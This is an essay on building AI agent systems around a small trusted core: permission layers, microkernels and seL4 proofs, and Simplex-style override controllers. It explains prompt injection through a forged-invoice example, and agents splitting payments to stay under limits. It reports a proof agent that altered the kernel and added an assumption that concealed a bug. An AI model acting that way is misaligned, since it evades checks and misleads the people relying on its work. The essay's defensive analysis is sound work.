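# Keeping the trusted core of an AI system small and stable while its capabilities change

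## The proposal and the terms it uses

An AI system that can act needs some part that determines what it may do. One design proposal puts that part, together with the means of human oversight, into a small trusted core that seldom changes, and tries out new abilities in isolated components around it. The idea comes from operating systems, where engineers have worked on versions of it since about 1970. The core is "trusted" only in the sense that its failure can break every protection, whether or not anyone has good reason to trust it. Everything else is the periphery, which can change freely and which the designers assume will sometimes fail or misbehave.

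Suppose a firm lets an AI agent handle its email and payments. When a supplier's invoice arrives, the agent reads it, finds the matching order and requests a payment of 3,000 euros. The request goes to a separate program, the permission layer. This program checks whether the supplier is on a list of approved accounts and whether the amount is within a 5,000-euro limit, then releases the money or refuses. The agent can't edit the program or the list. The firm's engineers replace the agent's tools every week and occasionally replace the model. Nobody examines a new invoice reader as closely as the permission layer, and the proposal doesn't require them to.

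Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on defining an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The language model in an agent only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, builds the model's input, gives it tools and carries out its actions. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, counts everything except the model as harness. That includes the permission layer, which belongs to the core, so the harness is part core and part periphery. This is awkward because the proposal requires one part of the harness to stay stable, while harnesses in general change quickly. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) observes that they tend to get simpler as models improve, and that developers increasingly train models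 with a specific harness in the loop, so investment in a harness loses its value quickly.

A separate check is useful because agents read material written by strangers. A forged invoice may contain an instruction to pay into a new account, and the agent may follow it. Hiding instructions in material an agent will read is called prompt injection. In the firm's case the payment fails because the new account is not on the list. Writing "never pay unknown accounts" into the model's standing instructions would protect the firm much less. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, point out that only the model itself applies such guidance, so text that arrives later can override it.

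### Four claims

The proposal combines four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. The trusted core is small enough for people to check thoroughly.
2. It stands outside the model and mediates every action.
3. It seldom changes.
4. The rest of the system is isolated, so that failures stay local.

Mediation means that every action passes a check that the acting program cannot avoid. A permission layer of a few hundred lines may be easy to inspect but useless if the agent also has a command line and can read the bank password from a file. A huge, unreadable program could still mediate every action. A core that is small and checks every action is still not stable if its vendor patches it every night. Isolation can also fail on its own, because tools that run separately still feed their results into the same model, where text from one can influence how another is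 used.

The size of a core also depends on what one counts. The trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security rules to hold. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, used the term for the whole set of access control mechanisms in an operating system, and advised designers to keep out anything not strictly related to security. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, apply a stricter test, counting all code that runs in the processor's privileged mode, whatever its purpose, because it can bypass security. The firm's TCB therefore includes the permission layer, the operating system underneath, the program that holds the bank credentials and probably the laptop on which an administrator edits the supplier list. If a vendor truthfully said that the core has 500 lines, the firm would still know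 little about how much hardware and software must work correctly.

A sandbox is an enforced boundary that keeps a running program from reaching files or networks outside it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes this boundary from permissions, which determine what the agent may do inside it without asking, and notes that the two fail independently. The sandbox keeps the invoice reader away from the payroll files, while permissions determine whether a payment needs a manager's approval. The blast radius of a failure is how much of the system it can damage. The usual way to reduce it is to apply least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as the principle that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires.

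One way to grant such narrow privileges is with an access capability, an unforgeable token that names an object and the rights to use it. Computer scientists usually just say "capability", but in writing about AI that word also means something a system can do. *HYDRA* (Wulf, Cohen and colleagues, 1974) describes a system in which only the kernel, the central part of the operating system, can manipulate these tokens, so an ordinary program cannot forge one. An invoice reader whose only token lets it read the invoice folder cannot send mail, however badly it goes wrong.

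### Interface, code and rules

The claim that the core seldom changes is ambiguous, because a core consists of an interface, code and rules, and a designer can keep any of these fixed while letting the others change. The interface defines the requests that other programs can send to the core and the replies they can get. In the firm's case, a request contains an account, an amount and an invoice number. The code is the program that checks the request. The rules are the policy data that the code reads, here the supplier list and the 5,000-euro limit.

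Raising the limit to 8,000 euros changes one entry in the rules, and no tool has to be rewritten. Correcting a mistake in how the program converts currencies changes the code, so someone has to check the program again, but the tools still work. If the firm wants every request to name the employee who ordered the goods, the interface has to change, and so does every tool that requests payments, including tools whose makers have moved on. Such a change can become impossible in practice. Ossification is the loss of the practical ability to change something because others have come to depend on its present form. *The Nucleus of a Multiprogramming System* (Brinch Hansen, 1970) observes, without using the word, that replacing the operating system on most computers was a serious if not impossible matter because the rest of the software depended on its conventions. Designers can leave room for later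 additions, as internet protocols do with extension points, but this helps only if the room stays usable.

The line between code and rules follows an older distinction between mechanism, which enforces, and policy, which defines what is allowed. For example, the requirement that a manager approve payments above 5,000 euros is policy, and the program that blocks unapproved payments is mechanism. If a programmer writes the number 5,000 into the program itself, changing the limit means changing security-critical code. Wulf and colleagues considered the failure to separate mechanism from policy one of the major reasons operating systems were hard to adapt. Nibaldi saw another advantage in separating them, which is that a new policy need not require rewriting the TCB or verifying it again. The hope that a core can stay the same while its surroundings change depends largely on this separation.

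But the separation also moves some of the danger to the supplier list, because anyone who can edit the list can send money anywhere without changing any code. Saltzer and Schroeder show how far this problem extends by asking whether a user called O'Hara could access a certain file. To answer, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the record of who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that record, and so on. The same questions apply to the agent. If some tool lets it add a supplier, the frozen code will enforce a list that the agent wrote. The proposal therefore also needs a gate, a check that decides whether a proposed change to the system takes effect, and the gate must be part of the TCB.

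Any check of this kind will also miss some things. For example, an agent that pays an approved supplier twice, each time for less than the limit, has broken none of the firm's rules.

### Where the idea comes from

Brinch Hansen wanted flexibility more than security. Most operating systems of the 1960s assumed a single way of working, such as running jobs in batches, and customers who needed another were stuck with it. The RC 4000, a Danish computer, instead had a nucleus that provided only running programs (processes), messages between them, and the means to create, control and remove them. The nucleus had no built-in strategy for allocating resources. Operating systems ran on top of it as ordinary programs, and an installation could exchange them while the machine was running, or run several at once. The nucleus took up 4,800 words of memory and the basic operating system above it another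 1,400. Even then, protection took time. A complete exchange of message and answer took two milliseconds, a quarter of which was spent checking validity. Brinch Hansen put off the final evaluation until people had designed a number of operating systems on the nucleus.

Security became the main concern two years later, when the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. Its planners had to assume that a legitimate user might be hostile and able to write programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that does this must be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

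Anderson compared GCOS III, a commercial operating system, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs called the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement switched off. Treating the supervisor itself as the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements, because it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Several penetration exercises had also already succeeded.

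The 1972 requirements cover the claims about size and mediation, but not stability. "Tamper-proof" means that an attacker can't change the core, but the owner still can. The case for leaving a core alone comes from the effort that assurance takes. If it takes a lot of work to show that a program is correct, every change means repeating some of that work.

Saltzer and Schroeder explained why the labour is necessary. A mistake that opens a forbidden path does not show up in normal use, because normal users do not try forbidden things. Someone therefore has to inspect the mechanism line by line, which is feasible only if it is small. For this reason, "economy of mechanism" is one of their eight design principles. "Complete mediation" extends access checks to start-up, recovery and maintenance, and "fail-safe defaults" make refusal the normal answer, as with an account missing from the firm's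 list. The principle of "least common mechanism" fits the proposal less easily, because it calls for minimising whatever all users share and depend on, which includes a trusted core. The two can be reconciled only by keeping every function that could run elsewhere out of the core. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings, not as absolute rules.

By the end of the decade engineers had built several security kernels, which tended to accumulate exceptions. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, attributed this to the policy the kernels enforced. A military kernel typically prevented any program running at a high classification from altering less classified files, since secrets might leak that way. The program that managed the printer had to run at the highest level to read everyone's files, so it could not delete a less classified file after printing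 it. Designers therefore exempted it as a "trusted process". With enough such exemptions, the kernel no longer determined what was secure, and a proof of security had to cover every exempt program as well.

Rushby proposed a separation kernel, which makes programs on one processor behave as though they were on separate machines joined only by specified communication lines. The kernel contains no security policy. Individual components such as a file server enforce the policy, and designers verify each of them against the requirements of its own job. An example running at a British radar establishment occupied about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. It was that small partly because the kernel did no scheduling and its designers banned direct memory access, the usual fast route between devices and memory, from the whole machine. The components that enforce policy still belong to the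 TCB, so a smaller kernel does not by itself reduce how much has to work correctly. Rushby (1984) wrote in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* that the difficulty with security kernels was still that they tended to be large, complex and unstructured. Biggs and colleagues trace microkernels, among them the formally verified seL4, back to the nucleus of 1970.

Pirch and colleagues apply the scheme to AI agents. The model takes the place of the untrusted user, the program that runs the agent takes the place of the kernel, and tools correspond to the calls programs use to request the kernel's services. The analogy is imperfect in at least one respect, because agents also acquire "skills", which are largely written descriptions of how to achieve a goal. The model chooses the actual tool calls while it works, so the same skill can produce different actions in different contexts. The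 firm therefore learns less from inspecting a skill beforehand than it would from inspecting a conventional program.

### The worry about a core that nobody changes

A core that stays the same also keeps its mistakes, and its designers may have prepared for the wrong dangers. The designers of the computers that Anderson examined, for example, had assumed a benign environment in which violations were accidents. The controls therefore contained errors and did little against deliberate attack, and Anderson saw little chance of adding security afterwards. A permission layer built in 2026 may contain a similar assumption, for instance that payment requests come one at a time and slowly enough for a manager to follow. Suppose that a few years later a hundred cooperating agents split one large transfer into pieces of 4,900 euros, and every piece passes. A new rule would help only if the code can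 add up requests over time and the interface carries enough information to show that they belong together. Otherwise the firm has to change the parts it meant to leave alone, even though several years' worth of tools now depend on them. If it keeps those parts easy to change, it gives an attacker, or the agent, another way in.

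## Microkernels: what a small trusted core did for operating systems

Engineers have worked with small trusted cores longest in operating systems. The core of an operating system is its kernel, which runs in the processor's privileged mode and can therefore access all memory and every device. Linux, Windows and macOS have monolithic kernels, which also contain the file system, the network software and the drivers (the programs that operate particular devices). A microkernel contains little beyond what needs privileged mode, and the rest of the operating system runs as ordinary programs.

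Suppose a word processor opens a letter stored on disk. Under a monolithic kernel, this happens:

1. The word processor executes a system call, an instruction that switches the processor into privileged mode and starts the kernel.
2. The kernel's file system works out which blocks of the disk hold the letter.
3. It calls the disk driver, which is part of the same program, and the driver fetches the blocks.
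4. The kernel copies the text into the word processor's memory and switches the processor back to normal mode.

Under a microkernel, the same request passes through several programs:

1. The word processor asks the kernel to deliver a message to the file server, an ordinary program.
2. The kernel checks that the word processor may contact the file server, then delivers the message.
3. The file server works out which blocks it needs and sends a message, again through the kernel, to the disk driver, which is another ordinary program.
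4. The driver fetches the blocks, and the replies travel back the same way.

Suppose the Wi-Fi driver has a fault, and an attacker takes it over by sending a malformed packet. In the monolithic system, the driver runs in privileged mode, so the attacker can read the letter, alter the kernel and switch off any protection. Even without an attacker, a fault in kernel code can stop the whole machine, as happened to millions of Windows computers in the CrowdStrike failure of 2024. In the microkernel system, the attacker gets only the driver's privileges, which are enough to disrupt the network but not to open the letter. A faulty disk driver is more dangerous because the letter passes through it, so an attacker could read the letter unless another program had encrypted it.

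This confinement also requires hardware support. Many devices write directly to memory, so a hostile driver could make its device overwrite the kernel. Rushby's example system avoided the problem by banning such access. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, instead describes using an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can reach.

### The price of messages

A service call takes two switches of processor mode in a monolithic system, but four in a microkernel system, plus two switches between the memory of different programs. Biggs and colleagues recount that microkernels were popular in the 1980s but performed poorly, and that some researchers thought the poor performance was inherent in the design. IBM's Workplace OS, which was meant to support several operating systems on top of the Mach microkernel, became what they call a $2 billion debacle. They also cite it as early evidence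 that a microkernel can support everything a full operating system does, so they evidently don't blame the failure entirely on the design.

Jochen Liedtke answered the objection about speed with his L4 microkernel in 1993. A message and its reply typically take 500 to 800 processor cycles on L4. Reading the letter requires two such exchanges, which take at most 0.8 microseconds on a 2 GHz processor, while a solid-state drive usually needs tens of microseconds to deliver the data. The overhead matters more when the file server already has the letter in memory.

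Proving a kernel correct need not make its messages slow. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, measured 224 cycles for a one-way message on their L4-style kernel, compared with 206 on a similar kernel with hand-written assembly code. Their proof did not yet cover the fast version of the message code, but they later added a proof for it.

### The arithmetic of size

The usual argument for a small kernel starts from the number of bugs per thousand lines of code. At 0.5 bugs per thousand, the 26 million lines of Linux in 2018 would contain about 13,000 bugs, and a 10,000-line microkernel would contain about 5. Biggs and colleagues chose 0.5 because it was the most optimistic estimate they found. They also cite an estimate of 6 per thousand, which would give the microkernel 60. The Linux total includes drivers for hardware that a given computer doesn't have, so it overstates the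 number of bugs that computer is exposed to.

New code can have a much higher defect rate. Klein and colleagues found 160 defects in seL4's 8,700 lines of C, about 18 per thousand lines, while the kernel was still under development.

Code moved out of the kernel still has bugs. A microkernel operating system with all of Linux's functions would have thousands of them in its file servers and drivers, but fewer would give an attacker control of the whole machine. Having fewer bugs in the kernel therefore helps only if the code outside it is effectively isolated.

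A kernel can stay small. L4 kernels grew from about 6,000 to 9,000 lines of code in twenty years, and in 2026 Heiser gave seL4's size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines.

### 115 critical vulnerabilities in Linux

Biggs and colleagues tried to measure the benefit on real faults. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that a public database rated critical (at least 9 out of 10 for severity) in late 2017, and asked what an attacker could have done with each if the same functions had run on seL4. Nobody had built such a system, and the application under attack was also hypothetical. They assumed it had no bugs and needed the network, stored files and the display.

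Two authors rated each vulnerability independently, and the third decided when they disagreed. They always assumed the worst, so they treated any fault that might let an attacker run code as one that did. They excluded three vulnerabilities that had too little information to classify, which left 112.

| Effect of the microkernel design | Number | Share | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Isolation removes the threat to the application | 33 | 29% | 29% |
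| A verified kernel removes it | 12 | 11% | 40% |
| The attacker can only make a service unavailable | 19 | 17% | 57% |
| The attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% | 96% |
| No effect | 5 | 4% | 100% |

An example of the first kind is a fault in a driver for USB devices connected over Wi-Fi. A subtraction could produce a negative number, which a copying routine treated as an enormous length, letting data from an attacker's packet overwrite kernel memory. If the driver ran as a separate program, it could overwrite only its own memory, and the application doesn't use the driver.

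On some Nexus phones, Linux mishandled memory pages that programs may execute but not read. Isolation would not have helped, because every kernel has to manage memory pages. An unverified microkernel could contain the same mistake, but a proof of correctness rules it out.

The study's example of partial protection is a fault in Linux's ext4 file system that could expose every file or crash the kernel. On a microkernel, only the file server would crash, and an application that encrypts its files with its own key would lose access to them without revealing their contents. In the study's text, the damage therefore counts as lost availability, the third row above. But its list of ratings also includes a loss of confidentiality and integrity, which would put the fault in the fourth row.

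Most of the 43 cases in that fourth row were attacks that gained control of the graphics processor, according to *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018), a post on Heiser's blog microkerneldude. An attacker who controls the screen can show a false password prompt. The last five cases include one involving a touchscreen driver that needs access to a data line inside the phone. An attacker can use that line to replace the phone's unsigned start-up software and take control before any kernel runs.

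Biggs and colleagues conclude that 57% of the vulnerabilities would fall to low severity or disappear, and that 96% would no longer be critical. The 96% includes the 43 cases in which an attacker can still steal or change data, which no longer count as critical because the attacker doesn't control the whole machine. If the compromised component handled payments for the firm described earlier, that difference might matter little to the firm.

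The study has other weaknesses. Biggs and colleagues assume that applications are written to distrust the services they use, which they admit is a best case. They transfer the known faults of Linux to a new system but don't count the faults that programmers would introduce while writing it. The raters had a stake in the result, since Heiser had worked on microkernels for about 25 years. When a reader of the blog asked why two USB faults had received different ratings, Heiser replied that it was hard to reconstruct the details after more than five years. Of the 115 vulnerabilities, 74 have identifiers from 2016 or 2017, so the sample may reflect what people were looking for in those years.

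Biggs and colleagues estimate the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. The 29% figure is probably the most robust, because it requires only that the application not depend on the faulty service and that isolation hold. Verification adds 11 percentage points. The study therefore supports the claims about size and isolation, but it doesn't address whether a core should rarely change.

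### What seL4's proofs cover

A small kernel can still be insecure. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in three commercial microkernel systems, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. INTEGRITY had passed a demanding security certification that included evidence of data separation, though the certification may not have covered the faulty parts.

Klein and colleagues went further by proving functional correctness, meaning that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. They wrote an abstract specification and a detailed one, then proved that the code follows the detailed one and that the detailed one follows the abstract one. Each proof relates the states of one description to the states of the other. Suppose the code is in state *s*, which corresponds to state *σ* of the specification. Whenever the code can move from *s* to *s′*, the proof must show that the specification can move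 from *σ* to some *σ′* that corresponds to *s′*. If this is true of every step, and the starting states correspond, the code never does anything that the specification forbids. The proof assumes nothing about how ordinary programs behave, so it covers hostile ones.

The kernel therefore cannot crash, loop forever or suffer a buffer overflow, provided the proof's assumptions are true. In 2009 those assumptions were that the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware all worked correctly. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, later reported a proof that the compiled program matches the C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

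A correct implementation can still follow a bad specification. The later work therefore also proved that the kernel enforces access control and limits the flow of information between programs. According to Heiser, in 2026 the proofs still applied only when the kernel used a single processor core, assumed that the hardware worked as documented, and did not rule out leaks through the timing of operations.

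The parts of seL4 that its proofs don't cover have contained faults. The seL4 Foundation, which maintains the kernel, announced release 17.0.0 in *seL4 News* in the second half of 2026. The release fixed problems in unverified configurations and followed an audit of code that the proofs omit even in verified ones. Some of the fixes were relevant to security, and the AI company Anthropic had reported a number of the problems. A buyer who hears that a kernel is "verified" should therefore ask which configuration the proofs cover.

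### The cost of changing verified code

The 2009 seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. Eleven were specific to seL4, and nine went into reusable tools and research. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected a second, similar kernel to need 8 person-years in total, about twice their estimate for conventional engineering. In his 2016 blog post *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, Heiser put the cost at under $400 per line, excluding one-off investments.

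The effort needed to verify a system rises steeply with its size. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs which suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. Linux in 2018 was about 3,000 times as large as seL4. If its specification were also 3,000 times as large, a proof would take 9 million times the effort, or roughly 100 million person-years. Dividing the system into modules could reduce this greatly, but the estimate helps explain why nobody attempted the proof by hand.

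Klein and colleagues also recorded what happened when they changed code that they had already verified:

- Local optimisations took little work, roughly in proportion to their size.
- A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to verify.
- Adding interrupts and new memory management took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.
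- Single-use access capabilities for replying to messages changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify.

The last change took a lot of work because it broke invariants, which are statements that must be true before and after every kernel operation. The team had proved more than 150 invariants. The earlier design restricted when the kernel could create and delete access capabilities, but the change required the kernel to do both while sending a message. Each invariant the team changed needed a new proof for the whole kernel, so the number of lines in a change is a poor guide to the work it requires.

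Such costs can keep needed improvements out of a verified core. Heiser cites a 2018 description of a version of seL4 that limits how much processor time each program gets, which matters when a car's safety functions share a processor with less important ones. In *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*, the seL4 Foundation reported that a donation had paid for the framework of a proof covering about 500 C functions and that it was seeking money for the rest. The proof of functional correctness was finished only in 2026, and at first only for RISC-V processors. Until then, users who wanted the new time limits had to run a kernel without a finished proof.

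seL4 still changes, though. The Foundation says in *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel* that the code changes only through a tightly controlled process. But releases 15, 16 and 17, all from 2026, each required programmers who use the kernel's interface directly to update their software. Those who used the Foundation's Microkit, a toolkit built on the kernel, needed no changes for release 15. Such a layer can protect the periphery from some changes to the core.

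Assurance can also decay even when the core does not change. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) describes an analysis that calculated an upper limit on how long kernel operations take. It became unusable around 2017 because nobody maintained the tool it depended on and the processors lacked reliable timing data. Researchers revived it in 2026 for a different type of processor.

### Proofs written by AI

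These figures date from when people wrote nearly all proofs by hand. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) put the original seL4 effort at half a person-day per line of code and predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, provide the strongest evidence so far. They used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, and found ten bugs in it. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, not counting rented computers and the two researchers' time. The proof covers several processor cores running at once, as well as the assembly and start-up code. Unlike seL4's proofs, it doesn't show that one program cannot learn another's secrets. It also doesn't show that programs keep making progress.

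Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof for 26 new versions of the source code. In the 25 cases they could measure, the median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two instructions from a person. These figures aren't directly comparable to the person-year for seL4's reply mechanism, because most of the changes only moved addresses in the compiled program. The longest update took 12.2 hours and included a new check in the code that also changed the specification. They found that changing specifications and invariants was still the slowest part of the work. Even so, 12 hours of machine time for such an update suggests that changing a verified core now takes much less effort than it used to.

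*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) gives a higher estimate of $0.9 million to $1.8 million, based on an average of $12.60 per proof goal and the 70,000 to 140,000 goals it attributes to seL4. That calculation uses pay-per-use prices for an existing proof agent, whereas Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid for subscriptions. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports a system that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a seL4 benchmark, but people had already stated those theorems.

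Proofs that are easier to produce weaken one argument for microkernels. The agents verified xv6, a small monolithic system with its file system and drivers inside the kernel. If proofs keep getting easier to produce, designers may be able to put more into a core and still verify it. However, xv6 is almost 4,000 times smaller than Linux was in 2018.

People also have to check what has been proved. The main theorem about xv6 depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, not counting the official model of the processor, so the part that needs human judgement is nearly as long as the kernel. Many of those lines describe hardware and could be reused for other kernels, but someone still has to read them. One theorem about recovery after a power failure was worthless because it assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh disk. The agents had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers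 learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished. Another agent could not complete a proof, so it changed the kernel and added an assumption that concealed a bug.

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but as *CAPRI* (2026) points out, it doesn't determine whether an automated repair stayed within the changes that the developer authorised. *CAPRI* adds a second program that compares each repair with a list of protected text and permitted edits. If AI agents maintain a trusted core, the gate should include this second check and human review of any new assumption.

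### Why Linux prevailed

In January 1992 Andrew Tanenbaum, the author of a microkernel-based teaching system called MINIX, told an online discussion group that Linux was obsolete. Tanenbaum argued that a monolithic kernel was a step back to the 1970s. Linus Torvalds, who had started Linux the year before as a student, conceded that microkernels were the better design in theory. But Linux was available and worked, while the free microkernel system many people were waiting for was not ready.

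Programs and drivers then accumulated around Linux, which made it hard to leave. When a reader of Heiser's 2018 post asked which microkernel system could run the usual firewall and server software, Heiser replied that anyone who wanted full Linux compatibility was stuck with Linux. Microkernels did better in single-purpose systems whose failure can kill people. Heiser reports that safety-critical systems generally use them, and that seL4 runs in some of NIO's electric cars. One 2026 project runs AI agents on seL4.

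seL4 is hard to use because it is so small. It has no file system, network software or device drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". The teams behind most successful projects up to 2026 had worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of their university. Several groups have built operating systems on top of it. One of these, LionsOS, has an Ethernet driver of 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same device. Since nobody can rewrite every driver, LionsOS can also run an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. This brings a whole Linux kernel back into the TCB of any application that relies on the device, so Heiser advises against it for safety-critical devices.

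## Flight control: a simple controller that overrides a complex one

A kernel can deny a program access to things it doesn't need, but an autopilot needs the aircraft's controls, so even a formally verified kernel wouldn't stop it from flying the aircraft into the ground. Control engineers therefore developed another kind of trusted core, which lets a powerful program control the system and overrides it shortly before it does harm.

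The computer scientist Lui Sha and several colleagues developed the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It has three parts:

- The complex controller normally runs the machine. It performs well, but nobody has proved it safe.
- The simple controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it can keep the machine safe.
- The decision logic checks each command from the complex controller before it takes effect. If the command would lead to a state from which the simple controller could not recover, the simple controller takes over.

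The simple controller and the decision logic belong to the trusted core, and the complex controller belongs to the periphery. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two controllers need not offer equivalent functions. An emergency brake, for example, can work without route information. The core can therefore stay small while the periphery gains capabilities.

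Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with software that sorts a list. One program is slow but verified, and another is fast but too complicated to verify. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, remove or alter any, then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or misses its deadline, the slow one sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, whatever the fast program does.

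A moving machine is harder to check because often nobody can say whether a command is the right one. Sha's decision logic only has to establish whether the machine would still be recoverable after the complex controller's command. If so, it allows the command.

### The region from which recovery is possible

Braking just before a wall doesn't prevent a collision, as Foo points out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of class slides on a paper by Sha. The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still succeed. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, define the set of such states formally. In slightly simplified notation, the recoverable region is

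*R* = { *x*₀ : for every *λ* in *Λ*, if *x*(0) = *x*₀, then *x*(*t*) is in *S* for all *t* ≥ 0, and *x*(*t*) converges to *E* }

Here *x*(*t*) is the state of the machine, such as its position and speed, after the simple controller has run for time *t*. *S* is the set of safe states, and *E* is a set of target states in which the machine is stable. *Λ* contains the conditions the designers allow for, such as different curves in a path. A state belongs to *R* only if the simple controller succeeds under every condition in *Λ*.

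The safety argument works one step at a time. If the machine starts in *R*, the decision logic accepts a command only if it predicts that the machine will still be in *R* at the next check and will come to no harm before then. If it rejects the command, the simple controller takes over, and by the definition of *R* it can keep the machine safe from there.

Consider a cart on a track with a wall at 100 m. The simple controller brakes at 5 m/s², so at speed *v* the cart needs *v*²/10 metres to stop. A state with position *p* is recoverable if *p* + *v*²/10 is less than 100. The decision logic runs every 0.1 seconds. At one check the cart is at 57 m, moving at 20 m/s:

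- If the complex controller asks to hold the speed, the cart will be at 59 m at the next check and need another 40 m to stop. It would stop at 99 m, so the logic allows the command.
- If the complex controller asks to accelerate at 3 m/s², the cart will be at 59.0 m, moving at 20.3 m/s, and need 41.2 m to stop. It would reach 100.2 m, so the logic refuses and the brakes come on.

Suppose the cart holds its speed. If the complex controller asks to hold again at 59 m, the cart would reach 61 m and still need 40 m to stop, so the simple controller brakes instead and the cart stops at 99 m. The calculation uses only the cart's position, its speed and the proposed command, so the complex controller could be a neural network, a person or a program installed a minute earlier.

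But the calculation does depend on the brakes. If a wet track limits braking to 4 m/s², a cart that starts braking at 59 m hits the wall at about 8.5 m/s, even though the decision logic worked as specified.

For machines with more variables, engineers commonly look for a function *V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px* that always decreases while the simple controller is running. Under that controller, the machine cannot leave the ellipsoid of states where *V*(*x*) ≤ *c*, so engineers fit the largest such ellipsoid inside the safe states and switch to the simple controller at its boundary. The true recoverable region usually has a less regular shape, so the ellipsoid leaves out some recoverable states and the simple controller takes over more often than necessary.

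### Replacing the complex part while it runs

The original aim, set out in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), included both safety and the ability of factories and the armed forces to upgrade software without stopping their systems. The paper describes a plant whose researchers had found a way to improve yield and quality. The software changes were simple, but the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had shut down the process, so the line manager refused to install the improvement.

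Engineers usually protect against failure by running copies of a program on several computers and taking a majority vote, but this makes the problem worse. It creates what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If the engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the rest outvote the upgraded ones and nothing improves. If they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

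Having separate teams write different versions doesn't necessarily help either. Foo models a program's failure rate as proportional to its complexity and inversely proportional to the effort spent on it. If one team with the whole budget can write a program that has a 90% chance of completing its task without failure, three teams with a third of the budget each would write versions that have a 0.9³, or 73%, chance. A majority vote among the three would succeed about 82% of the time, which is still worse than the single program. With a perfect check that could pick out any version that works, the figure would rise to 98%. These figures assume that the versions fail independently, which is hard to achieve, and perfect checks are rare. Still, they suggest that a good check can improve reliability more than extra versions do.

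Simplex replaces a program in stages. The system starts the new program and feeds it live data, but only monitors its output. Once that output has settled, the system turns the old program's output off and the new one's on. If the system is replacing several programs together and a switch fails, it can return to the old ones. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a computer balancing an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over without constant correction. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

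This is good evidence that a stable core can make the periphery easier to change, but weaker evidence for a core that seldom changes. The designers' first requirement was that an architecture meant to support change "must itself be evolvable", because any compromise between, say, flexibility and efficiency is best only for a particular time and environment. They mainly wanted to protect the interface. Engineers might surround a new component with safety checks and remove some as it proved reliable, without modifying the application.

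### Airliners and reactors

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its hardware has three parallel channels, each with three different processors, and its software includes two controllers. Boeing developed the sophisticated normal controller for the 777. The secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

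"Simple" here means that engineers understand the software well and have little left to check, whatever its length. This favors leaving a core alone, because a rewrite would discard some of the evidence gathered over years of service. However, that evidence covers only the conditions in which the old software has run. Sha reports no figures on how often the secondary controller has taken over, so the example shows that the arrangement is practical but not how much safety it adds.

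Nuclear power stations separate the two functions more strictly. Canadian regulations require complete separation between a plant's safety and control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2012). They also require multiple safety systems to be as isolated from each other as possible. At the Darlington station in Ontario, a control computer runs the process while two shutdown systems monitor the reactor and stop it if they detect dangerous behaviour. Lawford and Wassyng explain that each shutdown system has three computer channels. The two systems differ in their hardware, programming languages, development teams and methods of stopping the reactor.

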